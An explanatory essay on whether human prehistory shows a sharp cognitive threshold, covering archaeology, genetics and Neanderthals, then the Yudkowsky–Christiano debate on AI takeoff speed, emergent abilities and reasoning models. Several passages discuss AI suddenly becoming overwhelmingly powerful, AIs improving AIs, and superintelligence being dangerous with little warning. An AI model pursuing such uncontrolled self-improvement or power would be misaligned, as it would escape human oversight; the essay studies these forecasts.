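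The timing of lessons changed later than the type of contact between teacher and learner. Until roughly 200,000 years ago, repeating the same lesson was usually enough. After that, learners increasingly had to master steps in a fixed order and, from about 75,000 years ago, separate skills that they could combine. Colagè and d'Errico suggest that people needed good communication before they could organize lessons in these ways.

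Both studies find rising complexity between 600,000 and 300,000 years ago, but Paige and Perreault see a marked break where Colagè and d'Errico see "no abrupt change" at any time. The findings differ partly because Paige and Perreault examined stone tools, which can become complicated faster than the teaching methods Colagè and d'Errico examined. Colagè and d'Errico also inferred the history of teaching largely from how complicated the practices were, so it is not independent evidence.

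They go too far in saying that this gradual pattern appears incompatible with a single biological change behind modern human cognition. A mutation that gave its carriers 10% more children could spread through a population of 10,000 in about 5,000 years. The shortest period in their analysis is 50,000 years, which is too long to detect such a spread.

### What disappears from the ground

Lost evidence can make steady behaviour look like a jump. Suppose people left 20 durable hearths in every 100,000 years, and half of the surviving hearths vanished every 100,000 years. If archaeologists found every survivor, they would have about 14 from the last 100,000 years, three or four from between 200,000 and 300,000 years ago, and perhaps none from before 500,000 years ago. Hearths would seem to have first appeared partway through the record and then become more common, even though people had made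 them at the same rate throughout.

Wood is the most extreme case. *An Unprecedented Trove of Ancient Wooden Tools Uncovered at a Rock Shelter* (Hashemi, 2026) describes nearly 600 wooden objects or their imprints at Abric Romaní, a Neanderthal site in Spain. Neanderthals had clearly shaped 13 of them. Periodic floods and minerals in the water preserved the objects. Other Neanderthals may have worked wood just as skilfully at sites where it has all rotted.

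Poor evidence can also hide a real jump. If a technique spread everywhere within 1,000 years, but the date of each site could be wrong by 20,000 years in either direction, the technique's first appearances would seem to span about 40,000 years, and the spread would look gradual.

Colagè and d'Errico tested whether preservation had distorted their timeline. They scored each practice for how well its remains survive, how continuously it appears, how many examples exist and how easy it is to detect. None of these scores correlated significantly with the date of first appearance. They then moved a third of the dates by 10% and another third by 20%, and the order hardly changed.

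These tests make it less likely that preservation created the whole pattern. But they cover only practices that left something to find, and real corrections can be much larger than 20%. Before the excavation at Barnham, for example, such a list might have dated fire-making to 50,000 years ago.

### Was there a revolution 50,000 years ago?

The archaeologist Richard Klein argued that there was a real jump and that it came late. People with largely modern skeletons had lived in Africa for more than 100,000 years before they began to leave abundant art and ornaments. From about 50,000 years ago, tool styles changed every few thousand years instead of lasting tens of thousands. Modern humans spread across Eurasia, and Neanderthals disappeared from Europe within a few thousand years of modern humans arriving there. In a 2000 paper excerpted by MIT OpenCourseWare, Klein attributed both the new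 behaviour and the spread to a "selectively advantageous genetic mutation".

This is a pure threshold explanation. The mutation would have reorganized the brain without enlarging it, which would explain why skeletons show no change when the mutation is supposed to have occurred, but also makes the theory hard to test. Klein (1995) acknowledged that fossil skulls contain little or no secure evidence of brain structure. He also noted that the theory could be challenged by signs that some Neanderthals were capable of fully modern behaviour and that some Africans had behaved in modern ways more than 90,000 years ago.

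McBrearty and Brooks (2000) developed the African objection in *The revolution that wasn't*. They found nearly every supposed mark of modern behaviour, including bone tools, long-distance trade and pigments, in Africa tens of thousands of years before Klein's date. These practices appeared at different times, with the earliest signs at the start of the Middle Stone Age, 250,000 to 300,000 years ago. Colagè and d'Errico's later list is broadly consistent with this. They date the long-distance movement of raw materials to 300,000 years ago, ornaments to 140,000 years ago and barbed bone points to 95,000 years ago.

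McBrearty and Brooks refute the claim that modern behaviour was entirely new 50,000 years ago. Something important may still have changed then, because a practice can be rare for a long time before it becomes common. Colagè and d'Errico cite a 2023 test that found the rapid increase in symbolic objects after 45,000 years ago was real and not a result of better preservation.

Eleanor Scerri and Manuel Will have since extended the gradual view. As Colagè and d'Errico summarize it, Scerri and Will's position is that complex behaviour developed as a mosaic across many African populations, depending on their size and surroundings. On this view, a group could take up beads when it often met strangers and abandon them when its numbers fell, without any change in its members' brains.

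The archaeologist John Shea doubts that there was even a steady accumulation. The Wilson Quarterly's *The Revolution That Wasn't* reports that he examined stone tools from eastern Africa between 284,000 and 6,000 years old and found wide variation throughout, depending on local needs. People in recent centuries have also made very different stone tools, and nobody attributes those differences to evolution. Colagè and d'Errico cite a study of living African foragers whose symbolic objects would leave few lasting traces, mainly because the groups move often and use perishable materials. An absence of beads is therefore poor evidence that people were unable to make or value them.

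### What Neanderthals could do

Neanderthals offer another way to date the crucial abilities. Their ancestors split from ours more than half a million years ago, so an ability that both groups had probably either came from their common ancestor or evolved twice.

Neanderthals had many of the abilities in question. Those at Krapina in Croatia made jewellery from eagle talons about 130,000 years ago, long before modern humans settled in Europe. Others built stone circles deep inside a French cave about 176,000 years ago. Scientific American reports that their stone tools took between nine and 13 steps, well above Paige and Perreault's baseline. Some of their spear points were more complex than the blades *Homo sapiens* made at about the same time.

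Mogensen (2026), in *Did our human ancestors and Neanderthals share a common culture?*, describes a direct comparison from Üçağızlı II, a cave in Türkiye. Neanderthals lived there from about 77,000 to 59,000 years ago, followed by modern humans until about 47,000 years ago. The two groups had very similar stone tools and hunted in similar ways. Both also collected the shells of one species of sea snail, although many others were available, and may have used them as decoration.

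These finds count strongly against a mental threshold that only *Homo sapiens* crossed, at least for making complex tools and ornaments. They are compatible with an older threshold that the common ancestor crossed, perhaps around when Paige and Perreault's step counts began to rise. Defenders of Klein could rightly reply that a few talons and shells are not the same as the abundant art of later modern humans, but *Homo sapiens* in Africa also left no such abundance for most of its history.

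Neanderthals are also a problem for the conjunction explanation. By 400,000 years ago, they or their close relatives had free hands and large brains, lived in groups, hunted, made composite tools and probably made fire. They kept this set of traits for about 360,000 years without developing farming or metalworking. Either the usual list of preconditions is incomplete, or technology grows so slowly at first that 360,000 years was not enough. The late start of farming among *Homo sapiens* supports the second possibility.

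### The search for a decisive gene

Klein's theory predicts that human DNA should show signs of a very useful mutation that spread quickly. Such a mutation can spread so fast that everyone inherits it, and the DNA around it, from one recent person. Geneticists can estimate when that person lived from the differences that have since built up between people's copies of that DNA.

Each letter of DNA has roughly a one in two billion chance of mutating in a year. Two copies that separated 50,000 years ago have together had 100,000 years to mutate, so they should differ at about one letter in 20,000. Unrelated people differ at about one letter in 1,000 on average, which corresponds to a common ancestor about a million years ago.

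In 2016 Swapan Mallick, David Reich and their colleagues searched the genomes of people from around the world for stretches that everyone had inherited from a recent ancestor. They found no stretch outside mitochondrial DNA and the Y chromosome, which they set aside, where all living people share an ancestor from less than about 400,000 years ago. They could not examine a small, complicated part of the genome, so a decisive mutation could still be there.

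Population history is another problem for Klein. The same study found that the ancestors of the San people of southern Africa began to separate from other populations by about 200,000 years ago, and that the separation was mostly complete more than 100,000 years ago. A mutation that arose 50,000 years ago should therefore be much more common in some living populations than in others. Yet people in every population can master language and invent new things.

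The best-known candidate was the gene *FOXP2*. People with a damaged copy have great difficulty with grammar. In 2002 geneticists discovered that the protein it produces had changed twice since the human and chimpanzee lineages split, and Stanford Magazine's *Red All Over* presented the discovery as support for Klein. But Neanderthals also had both changes. Researchers then found a third change, absent in Neanderthals, that affects when and where the gene is active. However, the copies of *FOXP2* in people today last shared a common ancestor more than a million years ago, so no version of the gene swept through humanity 50,000 years ago.

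Many other genetic differences remain. The first Neanderthal genome, published in 2010, came with a list of about 100,000 places where nearly all living people have a change that Neanderthals lacked. Researchers know the effects of very few of these changes, so some could well have affected the brain.

Many genetic variants may have contributed, each with a small effect. One study of about three million people found 3,952 variants associated with how long people stay in education, although some may act indirectly, for instance by influencing when people have children. If the abilities behind technology have a similar genetic basis, many existing variants could have become slightly more common at the same time, and we could not trace the change to a single recent ancestor.

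The genetic evidence therefore counts strongly against one decisive mutation in the last 100,000 years. It also casts doubt on the theory that one mutation created grammar in early *Homo sapiens*. It counts much less against a recent change in many genes or an important mutation before the split from Neanderthals.

Cultural change can also cause genetic change. In *Why the Bronze Age was an inflection point in human evolution*, Dwarkesh introduces work by Reich and Ali Akbari, who used ancient DNA to show that natural selection has sped up in the last 10,000 years. Selection was most intense around 3,000 years ago and affected immunity, body fat and intelligence. Farming had already transformed how people lived by then, so cultural change probably caused much of this genetic change.

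### Sudden growth without a switch in the brain

The writer Sarah Constantin concludes in an essay on human intelligence that prehistory is weak evidence against a single point of origin. One of her readers wrote that brains grew for millions of years and levelled off about 150,000 years ago, when new behaviour was only starting to accelerate. The reader asked why, if large brains caused that behaviour, it hadn't been accumulating all along. Finding beads 100,000 years older does not answer this question.

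Constantin raises the possibility that behaviour and selection reinforced each other. Such a process can look sudden in retrospect even if no simple mechanism in the brain switched on. For example, if the number of techniques doubles every 100,000 years, half of them will always be less than 100,000 years old.

The practices that Colagè and d'Errico listed show even faster growth.

| Period | New practices | New practices per 100,000 years | Total so far |
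|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 to 2 million years ago | 11 | 0.8 | 11 |
| 2 million to 600,000 | 7 | 0.5 | 18 |
| 600,000 to 400,000 | 7 | 3.5 | 25 |
| 400,000 to 200,000 | 15 | 7.5 | 40 |
| 200,000 to 100,000 | 11 | 11 | 51 |
| 100,000 to 50,000 | 25 | 50 | 76 |
| Last 50,000 years | 27 | 54 | 103 |

The number of practices on the list took nearly three million years to reach 25. It then doubled in about 300,000 years, and doubled again in the last 100,000. Self-reinforcing feedback should produce this kind of acceleration, although the choice of practices exaggerates it. The list has separate entries for 11 kinds of art, most of them recent, but only one for the Acheulean, a tradition of hand axes that lasted more than a million years.

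The pace also rose unevenly. It increased about sevenfold after 600,000 years ago, before *Homo sapiens* existed, and more than fourfold after 100,000 years ago, when human brains were already close to their maximum size. A single threshold in the brains of *Homo sapiens* cannot explain the earlier increase, and the later one does not coincide with any known genetic switch.

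## Does human evolution give reason to expect a sharp threshold in AI?

People who argue from human evolution to AI usually compare only chimpanzees and modern humans, and rarely consider the slow, uneven growth of prehistoric technology. The best-known argument of this kind comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who has predicted since at least 2008 that AI will go from fairly weak to overwhelmingly powerful in a very short time.

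### Yudkowsky's argument

Yudkowsky and Christiano debated the comparison at length in 2021. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, expects progress that is fast but fairly smooth. Yudkowsky's argument there and in later writing comes to this:

1. The human and chimpanzee lineages separated only a few million years ago, a short time in evolution.
2. Natural selection works by spreading new genes, and not very many could have spread in that time.
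3. Human and chimpanzee brains have the same main parts. The most obvious difference is that human brains are three or four times as large.
4. Humans can nonetheless do things that chimpanzees cannot do at all, in many fields for which selection prepared neither species, such as nuclear engineering.
5. A small change to a mind can therefore sometimes cause a large, broad increase in what it can do.
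6. AI developers keep changing the design and size of their systems, and one of these changes could have a similar effect.

Yudkowsky concludes that AI could become enormously powerful suddenly, and that the systems before it might give little warning.

The biological premises are broadly right, but "not very many" genes is vague. Living people differ from Neanderthals at many thousands of places in the genome, and from chimpanzees at far more. Most of these differences may do little, but nobody knows how many affected the brain, so the "small change" could have been fairly large.

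The argument allows for brains to have changed gradually. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, accepts that our ancestors' brains grew a little at a time. It compares them to a nuclear chain reaction. Suppose a pile of uranium contains 1,000 free neutrons, and each leads to an average of 0.999 new ones. After 10,000 rounds, there will probably be none left. If the average is 1.001 instead, there will be about 22 million. The averages differ by only 0.2%, and the physics is the same in both cases.

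The argument also does not require the threshold explanation of human uniqueness. *If Anyone Builds It* suggests that the decisive change could have been communication, abstract thought, something nobody has considered, or a mixture of factors that each had to be good enough. In 2021 Yudkowsky sketched the human mind as a combination of traits, only one of which chimpanzees lack. In his sketch, chimpanzees already have perception, concepts and several kinds of memory, and adding some reflection produces a human.

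In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022), Scott Alexander scales human evolution to the history of AI research. If the relevant evolution began 500 million years ago and AI research began in 1955, the seven million years since humans and chimpanzees shared an ancestor correspond to about one year of AI research. Alexander admits that the comparison is forced, since evolution and AI research have no reason to run at proportional speeds. He also points out that the ratio of neurons between chimpanzees and rhesus monkeys is about the same as between humans and chimpanzees, yet the difference in achievement is far smaller. A threefold or fourfold increase in neurons therefore doesn't always have a dramatic effect.

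### Christiano's reply

Christiano had already answered the argument in a 2018 blog post, according to the wiki page *Changing selection pressures argument*. Natural selection favours traits that help animals leave descendants in their current circumstances. For chimpanzees, those traits have little to do with designing technology, doing science or accumulating knowledge. Simple changes that would have made them much better at these things could therefore have gone unused for millions of years. When circumstances changed in the human lineage and such abilities began to help with reproduction, selection could have improved them quickly. The jump would then reflect a change in what selection favoured, and we could learn little from it about intelligence in general.

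Christiano adds that selection cannot favor a trait for benefits that only distant descendants will get. It also acts mainly on individuals, who gain little by passing on their knowledge, even if their group gains a lot.

AI developers, by contrast, want useful systems from the start. If a simple change would make a product ten times better, they will make it. Alexander compares evolution to a company that keeps improving its products but has forgotten to set up a sales department. When it finally sets one up, sales jump from almost nothing to millions, which could happen only because the company had neglected something so obvious.

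Christiano's "slow" takeoff would still be very fast by ordinary standards. He defines it as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. World output now grows about 3% a year, doubling about every 25 years. Doubling in four years would require growth of about 19% a year. Alexander reports that Christiano gives a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

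*Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, by the research group AI Impacts, takes a similar view of what it calls "hominid variation". It argues that humans may not have been disproportionately better than earlier hominins at what selection favoured, which was prospering physically and socially in the short term. If so, someone aiming for human-like success could probably make a humanlike but less capable agent with a chimpanzee-sized brain. *Homo floresiensis*, which had a brain of about that size and apparently made sophisticated stone tools, is some evidence for this.

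AI Impacts also considers the argument that increasing brain size alone brings disproportionate gains, and that adding hardware would do the same for AI. It replies that if adding hardware were such a cheap way to improve AI, developers would already be using enormous amounts of it. A sudden gain would require the opportunity to appear suddenly, for example through a new algorithm. AI Impacts would take the argument more seriously if individual humans proved radically better than apes on particular mental tests, and if that difference explained human success better than the sharing of innovations does. The evidence on the first condition is mixed. Toddlers did no better than chimpanzees on Herrmann and colleagues' physical tasks, but people learn sequences far faster than any animal tested.

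Yudkowsky's best response to Christiano is that selection for a few tasks can produce a mind capable of a great many others. Human ancestors were selected for skills such as chipping hand axes and outwitting other people, and the resulting minds could also design nuclear reactors, though selection had never favoured nuclear engineering in humans any more than in chimpanzees. Christiano may have explained why evolution took so long to produce such a mind, but developers could still come across one.

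How suddenly they would do so is a separate question, and the two disagree about it less than they first appear to. Yudkowsky grants that generality should develop at least somewhat differently when people aim for it. He also finds it plausible that the first general AI will be cruder than our early ancestors' brains. But he doubts that it would stay weak for long, because developers could give it 100 times as much computing power, and no ape could enlarge its brain that much.

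Yudkowsky also objects that Christiano treats smooth progress as the default and then looks only for weaknesses in the counterexamples. An AI built on 19 of the 20 necessary insights might have much less than 95% of the final system's effect. The criticism is fair, but the jump from chimpanzees to humans is a single case, so it is no better as a default.

Christiano and Yudkowsky also disagreed about when one process of improvement overtakes another. Christiano argued that cultural change should have overtaken genetic change when the two were about equally fast. He argued that AI should likewise overtake human researchers when its abilities double in about a year, not in seconds. Yudkowsky asked when hominin intelligence had ever been exactly as fast as evolution. Archaeologists cannot date such a moment, but Colagè and d'Errico's list fits Christiano's general picture, since in it culture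 starts slowly and speeds up later.

### Ngo and Shah on what selection was aimed at

In *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020), the AI researcher Richard Ngo divided Christiano's reply into two questions. The first is whether simple changes could make chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture. The second is whether people will continually pursue every simple but powerful change to their AIs. Ngo put the chance of a yes at 50% for the first and 30% for the second, so the chance that both are yes is only 15% if the answers are independent. Even so, he became only slightly more inclined to expect a very fast takeoff, because the argument was speculative and covered few of the relevant considerations.

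To answer the first question, Ngo distinguished general skills such as memory and abstraction, social skills such as reading emotions, and cultural skills such as language, imitation and teaching. Chimpanzees have fairly good general and social skills but very weak cultural ones. Ngo considered three possible main reasons.

| Why other animals lack advanced cultural skills | Ngo's credence | What this would suggest about AI |
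|---|---|---|
| The skills are not very useful without human-level general and social skills | 40% | A skill could suddenly become valuable once other abilities are good enough |
| Selection does not directly favour the skills | 45% | Progress could be gradual if developers aim for the skills throughout |
| The skills are too complex to acquire without human-level general and social skills | 15% | AI could gain a skill quickly once it has the prerequisites |

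Ngo therefore gave a combined 55% to explanations that make sudden gains more likely. He supported the first explanation by citing Lewis and Laland's work on transmission fidelity, since better general skills could reduce copying errors and make culture much more valuable. He supported the third by pointing to how sophisticated infants' ability to learn language seems.

Ngo thought the second explanation the most likely but had doubts about it. Language is useless to a lone speaker, and listeners who benefit from it may not return the favour. But many altruistic behaviours have overcome such obstacles, for example by starting among relatives, so it is puzzling that early forms of culture did not. Ngo still gave this explanation a probability as high as 45% because he imagined people breeding chimpanzees for cultural skills, and thought the chimpanzees might plausibly acquire some after a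 few thousand years.

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, objected that Ngo had treated the lack of culture as an evolutionary oversight. Evolution selected for reproduction, not for culture or intelligence, and a monkey with slightly more culture might have had no more offspring than its neighbours. Developers, however, select AI systems for usefulness, and culture is useful. Shah would therefore expect gradual progress even if developers were no better than evolution at finding improvements.

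Shah gave the example of a physicist who picks up abstract algebra quickly after years of studying physics. A graph of the physicist's skill at algebra would show a jump that a graph of their skill at physics would not. It would be odd to call this a mistake in how they learned algebra, because they had not been trying to learn it.

Ngo replied that culture eventually greatly helped humans reproduce, so it is accurate to say either that evolution was not selecting for culture or that it was doing a poor job of selecting for reproduction. Shah agreed that neither description was false but thought the second was misleading, partly because people plan ahead far better than evolution does.

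Boyd and Richerson's start-up problem supports Shah on one point, because culture can be valuable to a group even while selection works against the first individuals who copy. The problem also makes Ngo's first two explanations harder to distinguish, because "useful" can mean useful to the individual or to the group.

Shah and Ngo still disagreed about what would happen if people bred monkeys for progress towards a technological civilization. Shah expected much smoother progress than in human history, at least if the breeders also selected for early signs of intelligence and culture. Ngo leaned slightly towards expecting progress as uneven as ours. This thought experiment isolates their disagreement well because the breeders' goal would stay the same throughout.

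Even if Shah is right about evolution, developers may fail to aim at what they want. Ngo expects them to overlook some important ideas, as the field did when it dismissed neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticized them in *Perceptrons*. He also points out that developers set a training goal and leave an automatic process to adjust the neural network's details. If they train systems on whatever is easiest to measure and hope that general intelligence follows, the systems' usefulness could jump for much the same reason that human technology did.

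A discovery can also have a larger effect if it comes late, when more computing power is available. In an invented example, an old method gains one point of ability for every tenfold increase in computing power, and a new one gains two. Switching methods raises ability from one point to two with 10 units of computing power, and from four points to eight with 10,000 units. The same idea therefore brings a jump four times as large if researchers find it later. But if computing power could make up for missing ideas, progress would be smoother. Ngo was unsure which was true but suspected that ideas increasingly served to make better use of computing power.

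### Pope on what each generation lost

In *Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn* (2023), Quintin Pope gives a more specific reason why the human jump should not recur. Animals learn throughout their lives, but almost all of that learning is lost when they die, and their genes change only slightly from one generation to the next. Human culture let people pass on some of what they had learned, which preserved an enormous amount of learning that would previously have been lost.

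Pope roughly estimates that culture advances about 100,000 times as fast as genetic evolution. If a brain makes two small adjustments a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation. Even if only one part in 10,000 of what people learn enters the shared culture, culture gains the equivalent of about 120,000 adjustments while genetic evolution takes one step. The estimate is very uncertain because nobody knows how one adjustment in a brain compares with a generation of natural selection.

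AI training has no comparable waste, because developers put most of their computing power into one large system rather than training billions, deleting them and keeping only a slight change to the design. They often train each new system from scratch, but each uses far more computing power than the last. If every system used ten times as much as its predecessor, all the earlier ones together would have used only about 11% as much as the newest. Even reusing all that earlier work perfectly would be a small gain compared with what culture gave humans.

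Pope does not rule out a fast takeoff. AIs could speed up AI research, or gather their own training data much faster than people can. But he expects these processes to produce smaller relative jumps than culture did, and he thinks we should predict their effects from experiments on AI instead of from human evolution.

### Kulveit's reply

Jan Kulveit thinks Pope is too confident about what happened to humans. *We don't understand what happened with culture enough* lists many ways in which animals pass things on without genes, including teaching, imitation, conditions in the womb and lasting changes to their surroundings, such as beaver dams. In monkeys, about 10% of the neurons in some brain regions respond both when the animal acts and when it sees another do the same thing. Kulveit infers that monkeys had a powerful way to imitate each other, and asks why such an easy gain would not have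 evolved much earlier.

These neurons do not show how much a monkey can learn by imitation. But social learning is so widespread in animals that Pope's starting point, in which all learning dies with the learner, is certainly too simple. Pope could answer that animals pass on too little of what they learn for it to build up. If so, a modest improvement in copying could still have started rapid growth.

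Kulveit suggests that animals may have used these channels only as much as was useful to them, until something else made the channels more valuable. That could have been fire, cheaper cooperation, symbolic communication, or culture becoming able to spread and evolve. He illustrates this with an imaginary spell that raises a person's fitness by 50% if they repeat one exact string of 128 ones and zeros. Our ancestors could have had plenty of capacity to learn the string without knowing what it was. There are about 3 × 10³⁸ possible strings, and a nearly correct one does nothing, so the benefit would come all at once.

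The story shows that channel capacity is different from useful content, and that Pope's calculation covers only capacity. It does not show that anything like this happened. Observing how well children learn today can't settle the matter either. Selection has been adapting people to culture for some ten thousand generations, so children's unusual ability to learn could be a result of culture instead of its original cause. Kulveit compares reasoning from children's present ability to inferring the origin of chihuahuas from how they differ from modern wolves.

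Kulveit also thinks AI wastes learning in an obvious way. In 2023, someone could explain a new idea to the language model GPT-4, open a new conversation and find that it had forgotten everything. This resembles the loss that Pope describes in animals, though developers can recover some of the learning by training new models on text that earlier ones produced. Pope's comparison of computing power leaves out what AI systems learn while people use them, and keeping that learning could bring a considerable gain.

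Pope has therefore given a good reason not to expect AI to repeat one particular jump. He also makes the stronger claim that we can learn nothing about the pace of AI from human evolution, but to establish that, we would need to know why human culture took off. The models described earlier show several ways it could have happened, and researchers do not know which is right.

### How a combination can bring a jump

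If human success depended on many traits that multiply one another's effects, AI progress could be sudden even if developers had to supply those traits one by one.

Suppose a system's output is the product of five abilities, each scored from 0 to 1. If four of them are at 0.9 and the fifth is at 0.01, the output is about 0.007. Raising the fifth ability to 0.9 increases the output to 0.59, which is 90 times as high. If the output were the average instead, it would rise only from 0.72 to 0.90.

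Anyone who measured only output would have thought that little was happening until the last ability arrived. When the first four abilities were each at 0.1, the output was 0.000001. Raising them to 0.9 multiplied it by more than 6,000 but still left it below 1% of the maximum. The last ability need not be special, since any of the five would have had the same effect if it had come last.

However, needing a combination of abilities causes a sharp threshold only if the last missing ability improves quickly, or is useless until it reaches some level of its own. If the fifth ability rose by 0.1 a year, output would rise by about 0.07 a year, and progress would look steady.

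People can also do whatever AI systems cannot. In a 2021 conversation with Yudkowsky, Ngo argued that culture was a sharp threshold for humans because there was no other intelligent species to learn it from. If a person supplies the AI system's fifth ability at a level of 0.5, output is already 0.33. When the AI takes over that part at 0.9, output rises to 0.59, which is less than double.

This is a strong reason to expect smoother progress in AI than in evolution, where each animal had to survive on its own abilities. It is weaker where the person is the main bottleneck, because a system that works 1,000 times as fast as its human partner might be much faster working alone. Christiano expects people to be contributing only modestly by the time AI replaces them completely. Yudkowsky doubts that this describes how cars replaced horses or how computers came to play Go without human help.

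### Why machines may not meet the same threshold

Machines can also gain abilities in a different order than our ancestors did. An animal that can hold only three items in memory can never learn the pattern ABAB. If room for a fourth item evolved late, in a lineage that already had good eyesight, skilled hands and a complicated social life, it could have made many new skills possible at once. Designers give a language model room for thousands of words before training begins, so it passes the four-item level when it can do almost nothing else, and its abilities don't jump at that point.

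Much the same applies to other proposed thresholds. Computers can copy files exactly, so their skills need not die out through small copying errors. Language models train on human writing from the start, while our ancestors had to develop language and then accumulate knowledge worth sharing. *If Anyone Builds It* concedes that language and science may not be critical thresholds for AI, because AI systems had some knowledge of both from the beginning.

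But machines could have their own thresholds. In the 2021 conversation, Yudkowsky said that human history should lead us to expect some "weird thresholds" in AI too, even if they were different. Developers can add hardware to a working system, which is impossible with a brain. Ngo answered that it was difficult at the time to make neural networks use more computing power while running. That answer no longer holds, because current models can use more computing power on harder problems. The supplement also lists better long-term memory and the point at which AIs can build better AIs as possible thresholds.

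That last possibility would depend on the strength of the feedback. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky argues that the key question is how much further improvement a mind gets from using its intelligence to improve itself, which he calls the returns on cognitive reinvestment. Human evolution provides little direct evidence about this, because people greatly advanced their technology without being able to redesign their own brains.

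### What the four positions imply

The four positions on human uniqueness set out at the beginning have different implications for how abruptly AI will progress and how hard it will be to build.

| Position on human uniqueness | How sharp AI progress could be | How difficult AI could be |
|---|---|---|
| Common ability with a threshold | Sharp, if AI approaches the same threshold from below | Probably not extreme, since several lineages were on the way |
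| Rare ability with a threshold | Sharp, once developers find the ability | Possibly very difficult, though developers can search for it deliberately |
| Rare combination, gradual effects | Gradual, as developers supply each missing ability | Depends on which abilities machines lack |
| Rare combination, rapid growth | Slow at first, then fast once the set is complete, unless people fill the gaps | Depends on which abilities machines lack |

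The first position favours Yudkowsky's argument most, because ordinary improvements alone could bring AI to the threshold. But the argument still requires AI to develop abilities in roughly the same order as animals did. If developers have already given AI the decisive ability in another form, AI may have already passed the threshold.

If the ability is rare, AI might make little progress towards general intelligence for a long time and then advance very quickly. Observer selection makes the wait hard to estimate, since we would find ourselves on a planet where evolution had succeeded no matter how unlikely that was. But developers have advantages over evolution. They know such a mind is possible, can study human brains and writing, and do not need every intermediate design to survive and reproduce.

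The rarity of a combination of traits is much weaker evidence about how hard AI is to build. An ape may have needed fire, grasping hands and a long childhood to develop technology, but AI developers already have power stations, factories and libraries. If dolphins and crows lacked only those ape traits, technology could be extremely rare in nature and AI fairly easy to build. But if they lacked a way of reasoning, AI developers might still have to discover it.

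Difficulty therefore mainly affects when powerful AI will arrive, and sharpness affects how much warning there will be. A single missing idea could take a century to find and then transform AI within months, while a long list of easy improvements could produce the same system over a decade of steady progress. Alexander notes that if progress were gradual, people could test slightly weaker systems and governments could respond before the most dangerous ones existed. If it were sudden, safety methods would have to be ready in advance. *If Anyone Builds It* holds that superintelligent AI would be just as dangerous in either case, and that a possible threshold is mainly a reason to act sooner.

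## Has AI so far advanced through sharp thresholds?

AI's record of rapid improvement is now long enough to check for thresholds. A threshold would appear as a small increase in computing power or data, or a small improvement in technique, followed by better performance across many unrelated tasks. If progress instead depended on a combination of abilities, AI would be excellent at some tasks and poor at others, and its failures would keep resulting from the same few missing abilities.

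### Emergent abilities

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues collected many tasks on which small language models did no better than guessing and larger ones did much better (*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*). They called an ability *emergent* if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 13 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, scored close to zero on simple arithmetic. LaMDA, a Google model, needed 68 billion parameters to do better.

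Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that most of these jumps came from the scoring. In one large collection of tests, more than 92% of the apparent jumps occurred under two scoring rules, one of which gives credit only if the whole answer is exactly right. If an answer has ten symbols, a model that gets each symbol right 50% of the time will get the whole answer right 0.1% of the time. At 80% per symbol, it will get the whole answer right 11% of the time, and at 95%, 60% of the time. GPT-3's arithmetic improved smoothly when Schaeffer and colleagues scored it by how far each answer was from the correct one.

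This is a good objection to the idea that something new switches on inside a model at a certain size, but a weaker one to the idea that a model's practical results can improve suddenly, because a sum with one wrong digit is still wrong. Wei and colleagues had warned that exact scoring could hide gradual improvement, so the two papers disagree less than their titles suggest.

Later studies mostly found gradual change underlying the jumps. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) fitted smooth S-shaped curves to several supposedly emergent abilities and could predict them from weaker models. In *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained many copies of small models that differed only in their random starting values. On some tasks, copies tended either to learn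 the skill or to fail, with few results in between, and the chance of success rose gradually with model size. A single training run can therefore contain a real jump even when the probability of that jump changes smoothly.

The model size at which a jump happened also varied by task and model. Even the jumps that remain however the tasks are scored look more like the many small steps in animal memory than like a single threshold at which everything became possible.

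### Do test scores share one cause?

Models that do well on one benchmark (a standard test) usually do well on others. Ruan and colleagues found that a single number for each model captured about 80% of the variation in scores across common benchmarks. In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), Greg Burnham of the research group Epoch AI found a similar general factor and a smaller second one. The second factor separates models that are good at long tasks but weaker at vision and mathematics, as Anthropic's Claude models were, from models with the opposite strengths and weaknesses.

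The common factor in AI scores shows that progress has been broad, but it would look much the same under either explanation. One underlying ability could be driving all the scores, which would fit the threshold explanation. But developers add computing power, data and better training methods at the same time, which could raise many separate abilities together. Similarly, height and vocabulary rise together as children get older, though neither causes the other.

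### What changed with reasoning models

The arrival of *reasoning models* in September 2024 is the best candidate for a threshold so far. These models work through a problem at length in writing before they answer. Developers train them with *reinforcement learning*, which rewards a model for results such as a correct solution or a program that runs.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight types of curve on four measures of AI ability, judging each curve by how well it predicted later results from earlier ones. Progress had clearly sped up on three of the measures. Two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all other models, described progress on those three best. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast.

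One of the three measures is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks on a scale where Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The best score had been rising by 6 points a year among non-reasoning models, and Epoch AI calculates that it has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared.

A pair of DeepSeek models comes close to isolating the cause. The Chinese company released V3 in December 2024 and, less than four weeks later, R1, a reasoning model built from the same base. V3 scores 133.1 on the index and R1 scores 139.7, a gain that would have taken about 13 months at the old rate. DeepSeek put the cost of the extra training at about $294,000, roughly a twentieth of what it reported for V3's main training. Lorica (2026) notes a larger gap between two OpenAI models in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. GPT-4o and o3 were about equally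 good at predicting text, but their capability scores were 127 and 149.

So a modest change in technique brought a large gain, but it is less clear whether the gain was broad. Epoch AI notes that the three measures on which progress accelerated focus on programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning works well because a computer can check answers automatically. Progress did not accelerate on the fourth measure, WeirdML, which gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. However, Epoch AI had only about a year of earlier WeirdML data for comparison.

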